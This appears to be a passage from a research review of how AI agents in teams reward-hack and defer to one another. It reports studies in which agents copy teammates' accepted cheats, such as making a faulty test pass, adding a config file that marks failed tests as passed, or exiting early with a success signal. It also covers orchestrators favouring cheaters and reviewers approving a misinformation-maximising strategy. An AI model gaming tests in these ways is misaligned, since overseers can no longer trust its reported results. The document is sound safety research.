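Studies of teams with fixed weights show which habits models bring to a team before joint training begins, but they can't show what an agent would learn from a critic's reward over a long training run. The closest they come to optimising against a critic is iterative self-refinement, in which a model rewrites its work in response to comments and scores.

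*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge. The judge commented on an essay and scored it from 1 to 10, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers also hired 23 people, all humanities graduates or humanities teachers, to score the essays using the same marking guide. Three people scored each draft without seeing the conversation behind it.

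The judge and the human raters scored the original essays similarly. As the rewriting continued, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. Only for grammar and punctuation did both sets of scores keep rising. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its later drafts were still rising.

The shared conversation seems to have mattered more than the shared model. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but that can't be the full explanation, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 with the same weights gave scores close to the human ones when it read one essay at a time. The judge's scores drifted away from the human scores when the author and judge had the same number of earlier rounds in context. When one had more rounds than the other, the gap between the judge's and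 human scores was no longer statistically significant, though with so few essays a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

A team can easily apply this result by having its reviewer read each draft without the earlier discussion. This is less likely to help once the author is trained on the reviewer's verdicts. Zhou's judge assessed each answer separately, but the generator still learned in training to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

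A similar pattern appears when agents revise code to improve a measured score. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues in which agents repeatedly rewrote programs using feedback from a test that took little compute. On KernelBench, which covers code for graphics processors, 73.8 per cent of the optimisations improved the test result but not performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8 per cent. This study extends the finding to code but doesn't replicate it, because it didn't use a model as the judge.

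### Copying a cheat that a teammate got away with

Agents can also learn from how an evaluator treats their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, and four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's wrong answer. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheating programs and rejected correct ones.

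The next table brings together results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

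The contrast between 4 and 94 per cent probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats in those teams arose spontaneously and some problems may have led to more cheating than others. Vaid made a fairer, controlled comparison by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

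The 44 per cent cheating rate among agents that saw no cheat seems to come from a single sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it. Agents apparently treated the acceptance rule as permission to break an explicit instruction. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often gave a similar reason for copying it, such as "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

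Permission can't explain the last row of the table. The AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. An agent interested only in the reviewer's approval would have little reason to copy code the reviewer had just rejected. But the rejected code still showed how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record, though no experiment has tested this.

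The agents in these cases imitated a method that worked and responded to signs that the system accepted it. They were not learning from a critic's reward, since no agent's weights changed and no agent received a reward for cheating. Most of the effect disappeared once a conversation ended. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

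Joint training could make these habits permanent. If a team's reward came from the same automatic check, every accepted cheat would earn reward. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples, and a team that readily copies cheats would already be cheating in many of them at the start of training.

Warnings from honest teammates could reduce cheating if they came early. When the cheat had no label, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a teammate warned them about the faulty test. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. A supervisor that accepts work quickly may therefore undermine a critic that objects soon after.

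All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating would spread in a team with sound tests.

### From a trained cheat to untrained teammates

In most of Vaid's experiments, the first cheat was planted. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started with a cheat that an agent had learned in training. They gave small open-weight models synthetic documents about the test environment, including ways to manipulate it. They then trained the models with GRPO on hard programming problems whose tests the submitted code could interfere with. One model learned to add a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed. Another learned to end the test program early with a success signal.

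Other models, which the researchers didn't train, then saw ten of these submissions as examples before solving different problems. The table shows how often they used this kind of trick.

| Model that saw the examples | Examples with the configuration file | Examples with the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
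| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The configuration file spread more easily, probably because it looks like an ordinary part of a test suite. The ranking of models also differs from Vaid's, where the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A model's resistance to one kind of cheat in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

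In some chains of agents on hard problems, the early exit became more common after the original cheater had left. Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions were also justified more often and more persuasively as the code passed from one agent to the next, though nobody had rewarded persuasion. Perhaps agents were more willing to copy a trick that came with a plausible excuse, so the excuses spread along with it.

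Hu and colleagues found that orchestrators could come to favour the cheating agents when assigning tasks. An orchestrator that does this rewards cheating, even if it doesn't cheat itself and no weights change. Code review reduced the number of cheats that reached the final output, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Deference between agents

Agents may also defer to each other without any example of cheating. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job, such as when a debater abandons a correct answer to match the others or a judge repeats a polished or confident answer that contains serious errors.

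Debaters sometimes change their answers for the better, so a useful measurement has to count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. If 100 disagreements lead 30 debaters to replace a wrong answer with a right one and 10 to do the opposite, the discussion has helped overall, even if some of those 10 were being sycophantic. Researchers can also vary how agreeable the agents are to separate deference from honest persuasion. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* varies agreeableness through the agents' instructions.

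Two of Vaid's comparisons help measure social influence on copying. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. But agents did not cheat more when the cheater recommended the cheat in a chat message (53 of 84 with the message, 54 of 84 without it). These agents seem to have responded more to what their teammates had done than to encouragement.

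Shen and colleagues studied a less obvious kind of deference, in teams working towards business goals. Ten of their 12 tasks were consulting assignments modelled on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software projects to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers gave each task both to a single Claude model and to a team of copies with different roles, then scored the results for business value and ethics. In the consulting tasks, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic had published for Claude.

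With Claude Opus 4.1, teams achieved better business results than single agents but scored lower on ethics. This was partly because single agents refused assignments more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but 78 per cent of the gap remained when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical.

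Because the work was divided, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. When a colleague raised a concern, others often ignored it and left that colleague out of later emails. Reviewers in the software teams usually ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a teammate to review it. The teammate had written a more balanced version, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

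The researchers calculated the ethics score afterwards, so these agents weren't gaming it. But a team with such reviewers would be a poor starting point for training agents on reviewer approval. If a reviewer accepts whatever passes the existing tests, an agent can earn its reward from the start of training without addressing anything those tests leave out.

A newer model reduced the problem in some settings. The next table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

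| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendations, the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low, or with GPT-5-mini, whose teams struggled even to send emails in the right format. So putting models into a team doesn't always make them behave worse, but testing a model alone can't show how carefully it will review another agent's work.
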